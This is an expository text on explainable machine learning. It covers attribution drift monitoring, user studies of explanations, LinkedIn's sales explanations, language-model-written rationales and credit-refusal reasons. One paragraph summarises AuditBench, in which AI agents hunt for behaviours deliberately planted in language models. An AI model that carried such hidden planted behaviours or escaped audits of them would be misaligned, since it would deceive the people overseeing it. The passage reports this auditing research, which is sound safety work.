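### Faults that explanations have exposed

A team at Uber found that a feature that was irrelevant during training had become dominant in production because the live data had changed. Integrated gradients exposed the problem quickly, and the team fixed the data pipeline. A feature can become dominant this way when it is almost always zero in the training data. Training then barely changes its weight, so a large live value can move the output in ways nobody has tested. Uber doesn't name the feature or the model, so readers can't tell whether a simple check on the feature's values would also have found the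 fault.

Uber also used attributions to assess new features that described users' behaviour. These features strongly influenced the top-ranked results of a large model, which Uber took as confirmation of their value. Their influence shows that the model used them, but not that they improved the results. To find out whether they did, a team has to compare the model with a version trained without them.

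Explanations can also expose a model that is accurate for the wrong reason. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a dataset for monitoring water quality, reports that 99.7% of a model's total SHAP importance fell on the columns that defined the labels and on copies of those columns. The model had mostly reconstructed the labelling rule, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

A driver-monitoring company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, using the same videos with different labels. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that affected the output, showed that both networks relied on the mouth. This was acceptable for detecting smiles but not raised cheeks. The second network had learned to rely on signs of smiling, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile.

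The company's engineers could work out why a network made false detections in a small set of videos, but not across 100 million frames. Averaging heatmaps across frames doesn't work because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. The company considered clustering similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each cluster.

In a ranking system, engineers may also need to see what happened outside the model. An article can be missing from a feed because the model scored it low, an earlier step never retrieved it, or a later rule removed it. Qiu and Qian (2019), in *Relevance Debugging and Explaining at LinkedIn*, describe how LinkedIn instrumented its live ranking system for debugging and built two tools to display the ranking information, one for search and one for the feed. Their summary does not report how many faults the tools helped engineers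 find.

### Measuring attribution drift

A fraud team may wait weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent, so it can't measure its model's current accuracy. Feature attributions can be computed without these outcomes, so *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) presents attribution drift as a possible early sign of falling accuracy.

The team explains a random sample of payments from each week and averages the absolute values of each feature's attributions. If it kept the signs, +20 for one payment and −20 for another would average to zero. The team then compares the averages with those from a reference period. The model, the baseline and the output being explained must stay the same, or the averages can change even though the payments haven't. The explanation method should also be repeatable. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, chose TreeSHAP over LIME because they couldn't have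 distinguished LIME's random variation from drift.

Suppose the averages for a small fraud model are:

| Feature | Reference period | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Cards on this connection | 20 | 4 |
| Amount | 12 | 14 |
| Email history | 8 | 10 |
| Country | 2 | 3 |

One way to compare the two columns is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure borrowed from search engines:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

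Here $a$ is a feature's average attribution in the reference period, $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in that period, and $f'_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th now. The logarithm gives more weight to the top ranks.

This week's order is amount, email history, cards, country. Their respective reference values are 12, 8, 20 and 2, so the numerator of the NDCG is 12 + 8/1.58 + 20/2 + 2/2.32 = 27.9. The denominator is the same sum in the original order, 20 + 12/1.58 + 8/2 + 2/2.32 = 32.4. The NDCG is therefore 27.9 ÷ 32.4, or 0.86. It would be 1 if the order hadn't changed.

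According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, its monitoring service automatically raises an alert when the NDCG is below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model goes from relying mainly on test scores to relying mainly on class rank. The NDCG is 0.69, so this change would trigger an alert. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows the log entry for another alert, at an NDCG of 0.76.

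The threshold of 0.90 allows some large changes. If cards and amount swapped places in the example, the NDCG would be 0.91, and nobody would get an alert even though the model had a new leading feature. The measure is also unaffected by any change that leaves the order intact. If the average for cards fell from 20 to 12.5 and the others stayed the same, the NDCG would still be 1.

Comparing the averages directly avoids this problem. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes how Google's service does this for each feature. The difference is in the same units as the model's output, so the fraud team would see that cards now contribute 7.5 fewer points on average. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, users set a threshold for each feature, and the check runs once a day by default. Microsoft also offers attribution drift monitoring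 with adjustable thresholds.

A team can set its thresholds by comparing ordinary weeks and choosing a level that normal variation rarely reaches. It should also account for the number of checks it runs. With 87 features and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each feature each day, the bank would get about six false alarms a week, enough that staff may stop reading them.

AWS closed Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs them to open-source monitoring tools and dashboards instead. The monitoring calculation is short enough for most teams to write themselves.

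### What attribution monitoring catches

In October 2019, Google engineer Claudiu Gruia received an alert that one feature had lost importance in a model that recommended content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also fallen sharply. Gruia retrained the model, and two other features made up for the loss. Taly and Sato report that another team produced the feature and that an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases. Counting missing values would probably also have exposed the problem, but it wouldn't have shown how much the model depended on that feature.

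Attributions can also reveal changes that checks on individual features would miss. In the earlier credit model, a missed payment deducts more points when credit utilisation is high. Suppose half of applicants use 80% of their credit and half use 30%, and half have two missed payments and half have none. The two features are unrelated at first, but later the applicants with high utilisation are exactly the ones with missed payments. Each feature still has the same distribution, so monitoring them separately would not detect the change. However, the average attribution for utilisation, measured from an applicant with 30% utilisation and no missed payments, rises from 31.25 to 37.5 points, and the average for missed payments rises from 41.25 to 47.5. The features stay in the same order, so the NDCG would not detect the change either.

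*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that shifts in attributions can reveal more than shifts in inputs or predictions.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The same work acknowledges that attributions can't detect concept shift, in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. If thieves start making small purchases that look like ordinary ones, the model will give those payments the same low scores and the same explanations as before, and its errors will become apparent only when the fraud is reported.

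A model can also fail because of a feature it ignores. Taly and Sato give an example in which the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, but the model uses only the first switch. This gives the right answer every time in training, where the second switch is always off, but the wrong answer every time in production, where it is always on. The attributions don't change, because the model still ignores the second switch. Monitoring the inputs would detect the change in that switch immediately.

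Zafar and colleagues tested tree models on deliberately altered data. For one model trained on US household spending, AUC fell from 85.4 to 79.5. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 50 equal to chance and 100 perfect. The five most important features stayed in the same order, but two of the top ten were replaced, so monitoring all ten would have revealed some change.

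In another test, they altered age and race in data on reoffending. The rate at which the model wrongly flagged people as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age wasn't among the top five features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only those features would have missed the harm. A team therefore has to measure errors for each group once it knows the outcomes.

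Monitoring explanations can raise false alarms when the model handles a change in the data well. For example, people spend more before Christmas, so the transaction amount may contribute more to many fraud scores while accuracy stays the same. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) warns that even drift in an important feature doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

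Combining several monitors catches more faults but can also raise more false alarms. Zafar and colleagues' system raises an alert if any one of its checks fails. It raised an alert in all 22 of their tests, including one where the AUC hadn't changed. They didn't test it on data without drift, so its false alarm rate is unknown, and they acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue.

It is best to find the cause of an attribution alert before retraining the model, because retraining could teach the model to rely on faulty data. The engineer can check for missing values and recent pipeline changes, then have people label a small sample of new cases to estimate accuracy.

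### Do explanations help engineers find faults?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a readable additive model with its own charts, and five used SHAP charts for a tree ensemble. The exercise included six common problems, and participants noticed only 2.5 of them on average, even though any expression of suspicion counted.

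To create one of the problems, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average. The charts showed an obvious spike at that age, but only four people questioned it. One participant accepted the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the data had three names for the same kind of government job. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

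The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw charts for the readable model answered questions about them more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts. Some participants got charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness highly.

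Everyone in both parts of the study had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. The data scientists were also mostly unfamiliar with the data. An engineer who works with a dataset every day might recognise a strange spike sooner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of defect in image models. They trained one model on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the attributions correctly highlighted the backgrounds. But when 54 people acted as quality testers for dog-breed models, some still recommended a model with this kind of fault. Participants firmly rejected models with other defects, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and the attributions had little influence on their decisions.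 The researchers note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

Attributions were also poor at revealing wrong labels. After the researchers swapped 10% of the training labels, the attributions for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a model trained on the correct labels.

A larger study tested the harder case in which the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They told only one of two groups which misleading signals a model might have learned. None of the three explanation methods helped the uninformed group. Only one helped the informed group, and only with visible signals. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the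 user chooses in advance, such as a pattern of stripes.

In separate tests on medical images, attributions sometimes highlighted a hospital's tag on an X-ray even though the model didn't rely on it. The researchers advise anyone who suspects that a model uses such a signal to take images that contain it and generate explanations for the output the signal is thought to favour. An engineer can get more direct evidence by adding the tag to other images and checking whether the prediction changes.

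*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging 2021 study of a Space Invaders program whose input left out its own ship. Showing non-experts what changes to the game state would have made the program act differently raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

Rachum and colleagues propose testing whether explanations help someone repair a fault. In their design, an AI coding agent uses an explanation method to try to fix a deliberately broken program, and the score is how well the repaired program performs. In another run, the agent attempts the same task without an explanation method. They have published the design but no results.

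This comparison matters because a tool can reveal useful evidence that the investigator never uses. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents try to discover behaviours planted in language models. One tool reliably exposed some of these behaviours when the researchers ran it for the agents, but agents that had to run it themselves found them in only about 15% of runs. Other tools distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that gains measured on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

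*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that tests with experts on deployed tasks remain rare, so a company may have to run its own. It could plant faults in copies of its model, such as a duplicated feature or a count in the wrong units, and ask its engineers to find them. All the engineers would get the data and predictions, but only half would also get explanations. Some copies should have no fault, so the company also learns how often explanations lead engineers to try to fix a working model.

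## Showing explanations to people who act on the output

Salespeople, fraud analysts and doctors often have only a few minutes for each case and can't inspect the model. LinkedIn, which has published the most detail about explanations for such readers, measured clicks and sales. Controlled experiments that measured the quality of people's decisions have had less encouraging results.

### From attributions to sentences at LinkedIn

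LinkedIn sells job slots, which employers use to advertise vacancies. A tree ensemble with more than 100 features predicts which customers will buy more slots when they renew their contracts. A salesperson who saw the raw list of attributions would have to interpret entries like "job_view_s4: 0.013". *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes the software LinkedIn built to turn these lists into sentences.

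The people who own the model first group its features by hand, in four layers:

| Layer | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | job_view_s3 and job_view_s4, the figures for two months ago and last month | Input to the model |
| Super-feature | Views per job | Each one gets a sentence |
| Ultra-feature | Job view, which also covers viewers per job | Removes sentences that repeat each other |
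| Category | Product performance | Joins related sentences into a paragraph |

They also write templates with gaps for the super-feature's name and values. For one customer, the software fills the gaps to produce "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." The same template works for applicants per job. More than 80% of the templates for job slots also worked for another product, which cut that product's preparation time by more than half.

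The attributions determine which sentences a salesperson sees. Each sentence takes the largest score among its features, and the software keeps only the top sentence in each ultra-feature. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the calculation goes like this:

| Sentence | Scores of its features | Sentence score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per job | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | Shown first |
| Job slots purchased | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Shown second |
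| Viewers per job | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | Dropped, because it repeats views per job |

Ranking each sentence by its largest attribution is simple but can put the wrong sentence first. Suppose last month's views add 0.6 to a customer's score and the previous month's views subtract 0.5. Together they add only 0.1, but the sentence about views is still ranked as if they added 0.6. Summing the signed attributions would avoid this.

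Other settings also make the sentences a less complete account of the model. In the sample settings, the sentence about views appears only if they rose by more than 10%, so a salesperson would never learn that falling views had lowered a score. Owners can also give less weight to features that salespeople find uninformative and add facts the model never received, such as the website a customer visited most. These choices may well suit a salesperson preparing for a call, but anyone checking the model later will need the original attributions.

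Even a correct sentence can confuse its readers. One early alert reported a change in the "distinct countries of job posts". Salespeople couldn't tell whether this meant the countries where viewers lived or where employers were looking for candidates. The data scientists met with them to settle the wording.

### What LinkedIn's tests measured

By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 salespeople were receiving recommendations with these explanations. LinkedIn compared them with older alerts that used fixed rules, and then with no alerts at all:

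| Measure | With CrystalCandle | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate, learning products | 5.9% | 2.4%, rule-based alerts | Below 0.001 |
| Click rate, hiring products | 2.3% | 1.7%, rule-based alerts | 0.012 |
| Upsell rate, job slots | 17.0% | 14.0%, no alerts | 0.084 |
| Upsell rate, recruiting software | 9.6% | 5.9%, no alerts | 0.214 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and neither upsell result meets that standard. Hiring freezes during the pandemic also reduced the number of sales in the recruiting software test.

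The click rates are statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The new alerts used a model to choose accounts, so salespeople may have clicked more because the accounts were better. To reduce the effect of novelty, LinkedIn waited a month after launch before counting clicks, but it didn't assign the two kinds of alert at random. In a separate survey, ten salespeople gave the recommendations an average helpfulness rating of 3.5 out of 5.

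In the upsell tests, LinkedIn randomly divided each salesperson's accounts into two groups and showed alerts for only one. The other group had neither predictions nor explanations, so the tests can't show whether the explanations helped. Salespeople might have done equally well with only a list of promising accounts.

The same limitation applies to a later test of Account Prioritizer, which predicts whether customers will spend more or less and uses CrystalCandle to explain its predictions. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports that salespeople in a focus group wanted reasons they could check against their own knowledge. For six months, LinkedIn showed each salesperson scores and explanations for a random half of their accounts, and no scores for the other half. It balanced the halves by size, region and type of customer, and each group had about 4,500 accounts. Among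 salespeople who opened the tool at least once, renewal bookings relative to target were 8.08% higher for the accounts with scores. The paper gives no margin of error.

The design may also overstate the benefit to LinkedIn, because the same salespeople handled both groups. If the scores led a salesperson to win a sale at a scored account but lose one at a neglected unscored account, LinkedIn's total sales would stay the same, but the gap between the groups would grow by two sales.

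In a follow-up study, salespeople who became regular users of the tool did 20.4% better on the same measure than matched colleagues who remained occasional users. But the regular users chose to use it more, and this study could not separate the effect of the scores from that of the explanations either.

### Testing the explanation itself

To test whether an explanation helps, a study needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without it. A placebo group, which sees something that looks like an explanation but contains no information, can also show whether people respond to the explanation's content.

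Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a placebo test with 796 people recruited online. Participants saw bar charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in the real world. Some charts showed SHAP values, and others showed the weights of ridge or lasso, two kinds of linear regression. The placebo charts showed random numbers. The percentages of correct choices were:

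| Chart | 19 numeric features | With eight extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the larger set of features, SHAP did best, with 69.5% of choices correct, compared with 60.2% for random charts. The screen also showed each model's error on the example, and choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer in six of the ten examples. Without the placebo group that saw random charts, SHAP would have appeared to improve on guessing by almost 20 points, when it beat the random charts by only about nine. With the smaller set of features, none of the real charts beat the random ones by more than six points. The participants were novices, and choosing between models is a different task from deciding a case.

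Nguyen and colleagues showed people a photograph, the AI's label for it and its confidence score, and asked them to decide whether the label was correct. On ordinary objects, accepting or rejecting labels automatically by confidence score was right about 81% of the time. People got about 85% right, and heatmaps raised this to between 87% and 89%. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the AI being explained. It helped about as much as the real explanations, so the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object.

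On photographs of dog breeds, the automatic rule was right about 81% of the time and people were right around 76% of the time, with or without heatmaps. Most participants probably couldn't tell similar breeds apart, so seeing which part of the dog the model had used did little to help them check its answer.

A firm can run a similar test on old cases with known outcomes. It could give one group of fraud analysts the score alone, a second group the score with its explanation, and a third group the score with an explanation from another payment. If the second and third groups do equally well, the content of the explanations isn't helping. The firm should count both the fraudulent and the honest payments that analysts release.

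### When explanations improve decisions

On average, explanations add little to the benefit of AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People with explained AI advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

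Results in medicine are similarly mixed. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

The main danger is over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by making the advice sound well thought out. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations written by a language model increased confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. The participants were primary care doctors and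 laypeople diagnosing skin lesions from images (DHInsights, 2026).

Explanations are more useful when readers can check them. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* concludes from earlier research that the benefit depends largely on whether people can verify the AI's output. In Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues' *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), heatmaps helped experts inspect images. An expert can look at the highlighted area and see whether it shows a defect. Similarly, a fraud analyst could check the card count in the hotel example against the payment log.

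A checkable explanation can be useful even when the prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* found cases where both the AI and the person had been wrong, but the person reached the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. Explanations can also help people decide when to use the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who had learned how an AI generally made its predictions judged their own ability better and delegated tasks to the AI more effectively.

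Readers also need to learn how often the AI is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In tests that gave people explanations but never the correct answers, there was a clear shortfall of 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range included zero. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from tests that gave correct answers as feedback, and no study had varied this feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

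Feedback is hard to arrange for a fraud team. Reports of fraud arrive late, and the team never learns whether a blocked payment was honest. The firm could let a small random sample of low-value blocked payments through and tell analysts what happened. It could also train analysts on old cases, showing them the outcome immediately after each decision.

HospiMedica reports that seeing explanations before forming their own view made people rely more on the AI. A firm could therefore have analysts enter a provisional decision before they see the explanation. This takes extra time, so the firm might reserve it for large payments or cases near the threshold.

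### Sentences written by a language model

A language model can write more varied and natural sentences than a template and can connect several features in one explanation, but it can also change the features' meaning. The usual method is to give it the case's feature values, the prediction and the highest-ranked attributions, and ask for a short explanation.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education. They checked whether each explanation gave the correct feature values, said correctly whether each feature had helped or hurt, and put the features in the right order:

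| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Stronger models have come out since Van den Bulck and colleagues chose these five, but companies often use small models for high-volume work because they cost less. If the example bank gave three reasons for each of its 3,900 flagged payments a day, even the best error rate for direction, 1.4%, would produce about 160 reasons a day that give the wrong direction.

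Most of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In one employment dataset, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the assumption that more experience would lead to a more favourable prediction. This mistake affected more women than men, since more of the women had that amount of experience. GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex would not fix this error, because the experience figure triggers it.

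Language models also made up reasons when the attributions contained none. In a third of the student cases, all three leading features counted towards passing, yet the system assigned the student to remedial classes. Some explanations cited past difficulties for students with no failed classes. The threshold was a 10% predicted risk of failing, so the system could assign students to remedial classes even when their leading features all lowered that risk. As in the loan example, a baseline just on the other side of the threshold would be more likely to reveal a real reason.

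Software can catch some of these mistakes before anyone reads the explanation. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts the value, direction and rank of each feature from a draft. The system compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections back for another draft. But the extraction can be wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a similar step fully correct for 94 of 100 explanations. The comparison also can't verify claims that the table doesn't cover. For example, a draft could correctly report that long experience helped an employee and then add, without evidence, that it shows commitment.

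An accurate explanation may still not help its reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of household electricity forecasts, using two language models in place of human readers. Adding a written explanation to the SHAP values didn't significantly improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. On one task, it raised their average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5, but an explanation of a different forecast raised it almost as much, to 3.90.

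In another test, the researchers corrupted the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. Readers spotted the problem in 30% of cases without a written explanation and 15% with one, because the text made the strange inputs sound sensible. People may react differently, but the result suggests that software should check for unusual inputs separately and show any warning before the explanation.

Templates are usually better than generated text for staff who see the same kinds of cases every day. A template can still contain a mistake, but correcting it once fixes every future sentence produced from it. A language model can help draft the templates, which staff then approve and ordinary code fills in. Generated text makes more sense when cases vary too much for templates and someone has time to check it.

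### Conversational explainers

A chat interface lets readers ask for the explanation they need, such as the main reasons for a prediction or the effect of changing one value. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat interface with a dashboard in a study of 306 people deciding on loan applications. Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and explanations, and could then revise their decision. The chat interface brought limited improvements in understanding and trust, but people relied too much on the AI with both designs. A version that used a language model made this overreliance worse. The researchers suggest that being able to explore explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

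In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) similarly compared a chat with a dashboard for explaining a model that predicts heart disease. Both used the same model and explanation methods. Ten people took part, but the researchers rejected half of the submissions because of signs that participants had misused AI or taken part only for the payment. The remaining five, who were healthcare students and professionals, were too few to show which design is better.

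When Barbu and colleagues asked which feature mattered most for a particular patient, four of the five participants answered correctly using the chat. Using the dashboard, all five named the most important feature for the model as a whole, because the charts for the patient and the model appeared side by side. But one participant thought that Gemini, the language model running the chat, was also predicting heart disease. Someone who makes that mistake may judge the prediction by how well the chatbot writes.

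The chat system never shows results to the language model, so the model cannot misreport them. The language model reads the question and chooses a calculation, such as SHAP values for patient 42. Separate software runs the calculation and puts the results into a fixed template. This design also keeps patient records away from the company that runs the language model.

The language model can still choose the wrong calculation. In tests with 343 questions and other messages, the best of six language models chose correctly about 90% of the time and the worst 72%. The model used with participants scored 87% overall but only 13% on requests that conflicted with earlier parts of the conversation. When a question didn't name a patient, some models picked patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A doctor could then receive an accurate explanation for the wrong patient, so the patient's name and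 the requested calculation should appear above every answer.

In follow-up interviews, three participants all wanted chat and dashboard combined. They also encountered problems that neither design solved. For example, the software showed cholesterol in mg/dl, while Estonian doctors use mmol/L, and general practitioners there don't have access to one of the model's features.

### Notices for consumers

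Consumers usually get much shorter explanations, such as "Because you watched" above a row of films. In their 2015 article *The Netflix Recommender System*, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, both then at Netflix, explained how these rows worked. Each row started with one title the viewer had watched. An algorithm ranked other titles by similarity to it, without using information about the viewer. Personalised algorithms then chose which rows to show and which of the similar titles to include.

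The notice therefore correctly identified where the suggestions came from but didn't explain why that row was chosen over another. Another service could use the same words less honestly by ranking films with a neural network and then searching the viewer's history for a similar title to put in the caption. That caption would make the suggestion seem plausible but wouldn't describe how the network ranked it.

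A company can test whether a "Because you watched" notice is accurate by removing the named title from the viewer's history and running the recommender again. If the suggested film falls much further in the ranking than it does after removing a random title, the named title influenced the recommendation. If its ranking barely changes, "Similar to a film you watched" would be more accurate.

Athanasios Andreou and colleagues placed their own advertisements on Facebook for *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) and compared the targeting they had chosen with the explanations Facebook gave under "Why am I seeing this?". Apart from basic details such as age and location, each explanation gave at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had selected, and it tended to be the most common one. If an advertisement was aimed at people interested in both travel and a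 rare illness, the explanation might therefore mention only travel and omit the more sensitive reason, which the person would be more likely to object to.

An advertiser's targeting is also only part of why someone sees an advertisement. The targeting might make two million people eligible, and the platform's models then predict who is likely to respond and help decide who sees it. In 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, began adding topics to its notices to show how people's activity may inform these models. The topics give people more information than the targeting alone, but they don't show how much each topic mattered or whether the advertisement would have appeared without it.

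Even an accurate explanation can serve the company better than the customer. In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked people to rate books after seeing only an explanation of why a system had recommended them, and again after learning more about the books. People tended to overestimate how much they would like a book when the explanation showed how readers with similar tastes had rated it. Their estimates were more accurate when the explanation listed the keywords or their own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. A company that measured only clicks might choose the first kind of explanation, so it should also check whether people finish the film, keep the purchase or hide the advertisement.

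## Giving people the reasons for a decision about them

A lender that refuses someone credit often has to explain why. US law requires a short list of the main reasons. EU law gives people a broader right to understand how an automated system used their data. A lender can comply with either rule without showing that its decision was right.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender can't just write that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

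*Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), the official commentary on Regulation B from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the letter has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The letter doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help.

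The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either from all applicants or only from those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. A lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

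### What the withdrawn guidance changed

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first, in 2022, stated that a lender using a complex algorithm owes applicants specific reasons, like any other lender, and can't use the model's opacity as an excuse. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned that if the real reason isn't on the checklist in Regulation B's sample refusal letters, lenders shouldn't just tick the nearest item. For example, a lender that refused someone because of their profession shouldn't write "insufficient income".

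The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while it reviews the documents. In the meantime, it doesn't intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from them, and it is cutting its enforcement back to what statute requires.

The duty to give specific reasons remains, because the notice withdraws guidance without amending the Act or Regulation B. Regulation B, as published on the legal site Lexaris, still requires lenders to notify applicants of the action they take. The main point of the 2023 circular also has a basis in older text. Under the Federal Reserve's own version of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the sample forms are illustrative and cover only some of the factors that lenders commonly consider. The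 withdrawal makes a federal investigation less likely, but other regulators and refused applicants can still bring cases, so a lender would be unwise to send vaguer letters.

### From attributions to a letter

The refused applicant in the earlier credit example uses 80% of their available credit, has two missed payments and has three years of credit history. They scored 506, below the pass mark of 620. If one typical applicant represents each of the commentary's two comparison groups, the first reason for the refusal depends on the group, based on the Shapley values calculated earlier. It is utilisation when the comparison is with the average applicant (−87.5 points, against −47.5 for missed payments), but missed payments when it is with an applicant just above the pass mark (−115, against −15 for utilisation).

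A lender could truthfully send a letter based on either comparison. The second is better suited to a refusal, so the letter might read:

*We refused your application mainly because your credit record shows two missed payments. You were also using 80% of your available credit.*

Length of credit history accounts for only 2 of the 132 points between this applicant and one who barely passed, so the letter can leave it out. Replacing "two missed payments" with "credit history" would be a mistake, because the applicant couldn't tell whether the problem was the missed payments or the short record.

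The commentary's two methods work best for scorecards, where each factor has its own points and the comparison is a simple subtraction. The example model also has a term that combines utilisation and missed payments. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses 50 points for utilisation alone, 20 for missed payments alone, 14 for length of history and 65 for the combination. Shapley values assign 37.5 of those 65 points to utilisation and 27.5 to missed payments. If the lender instead assigned all 65 to missed payments, that factor would total 85 points and become the first reason, even with the same comparison group.

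Neither Regulation B nor the commentary explains how to divide a shared effect like this. A lender that uses Shapley values should therefore document why its results are substantially similar to those of a listed method. One way is to fit an ordinary scorecard to the same applicants and check how often the two approaches give the same principal reasons.

The software that writes the letters should use only the factors that lowered the score, and a factor should have to reach a minimum size to count as a principal reason. If the lender sets this minimum at 10% of the gap, utilisation just qualifies in the example, with 15 of 132 points. Staff should approve one sentence for each factor or group of factors in advance, so that nobody has to interpret a feature name when a letter is due.

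### The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this phrase gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

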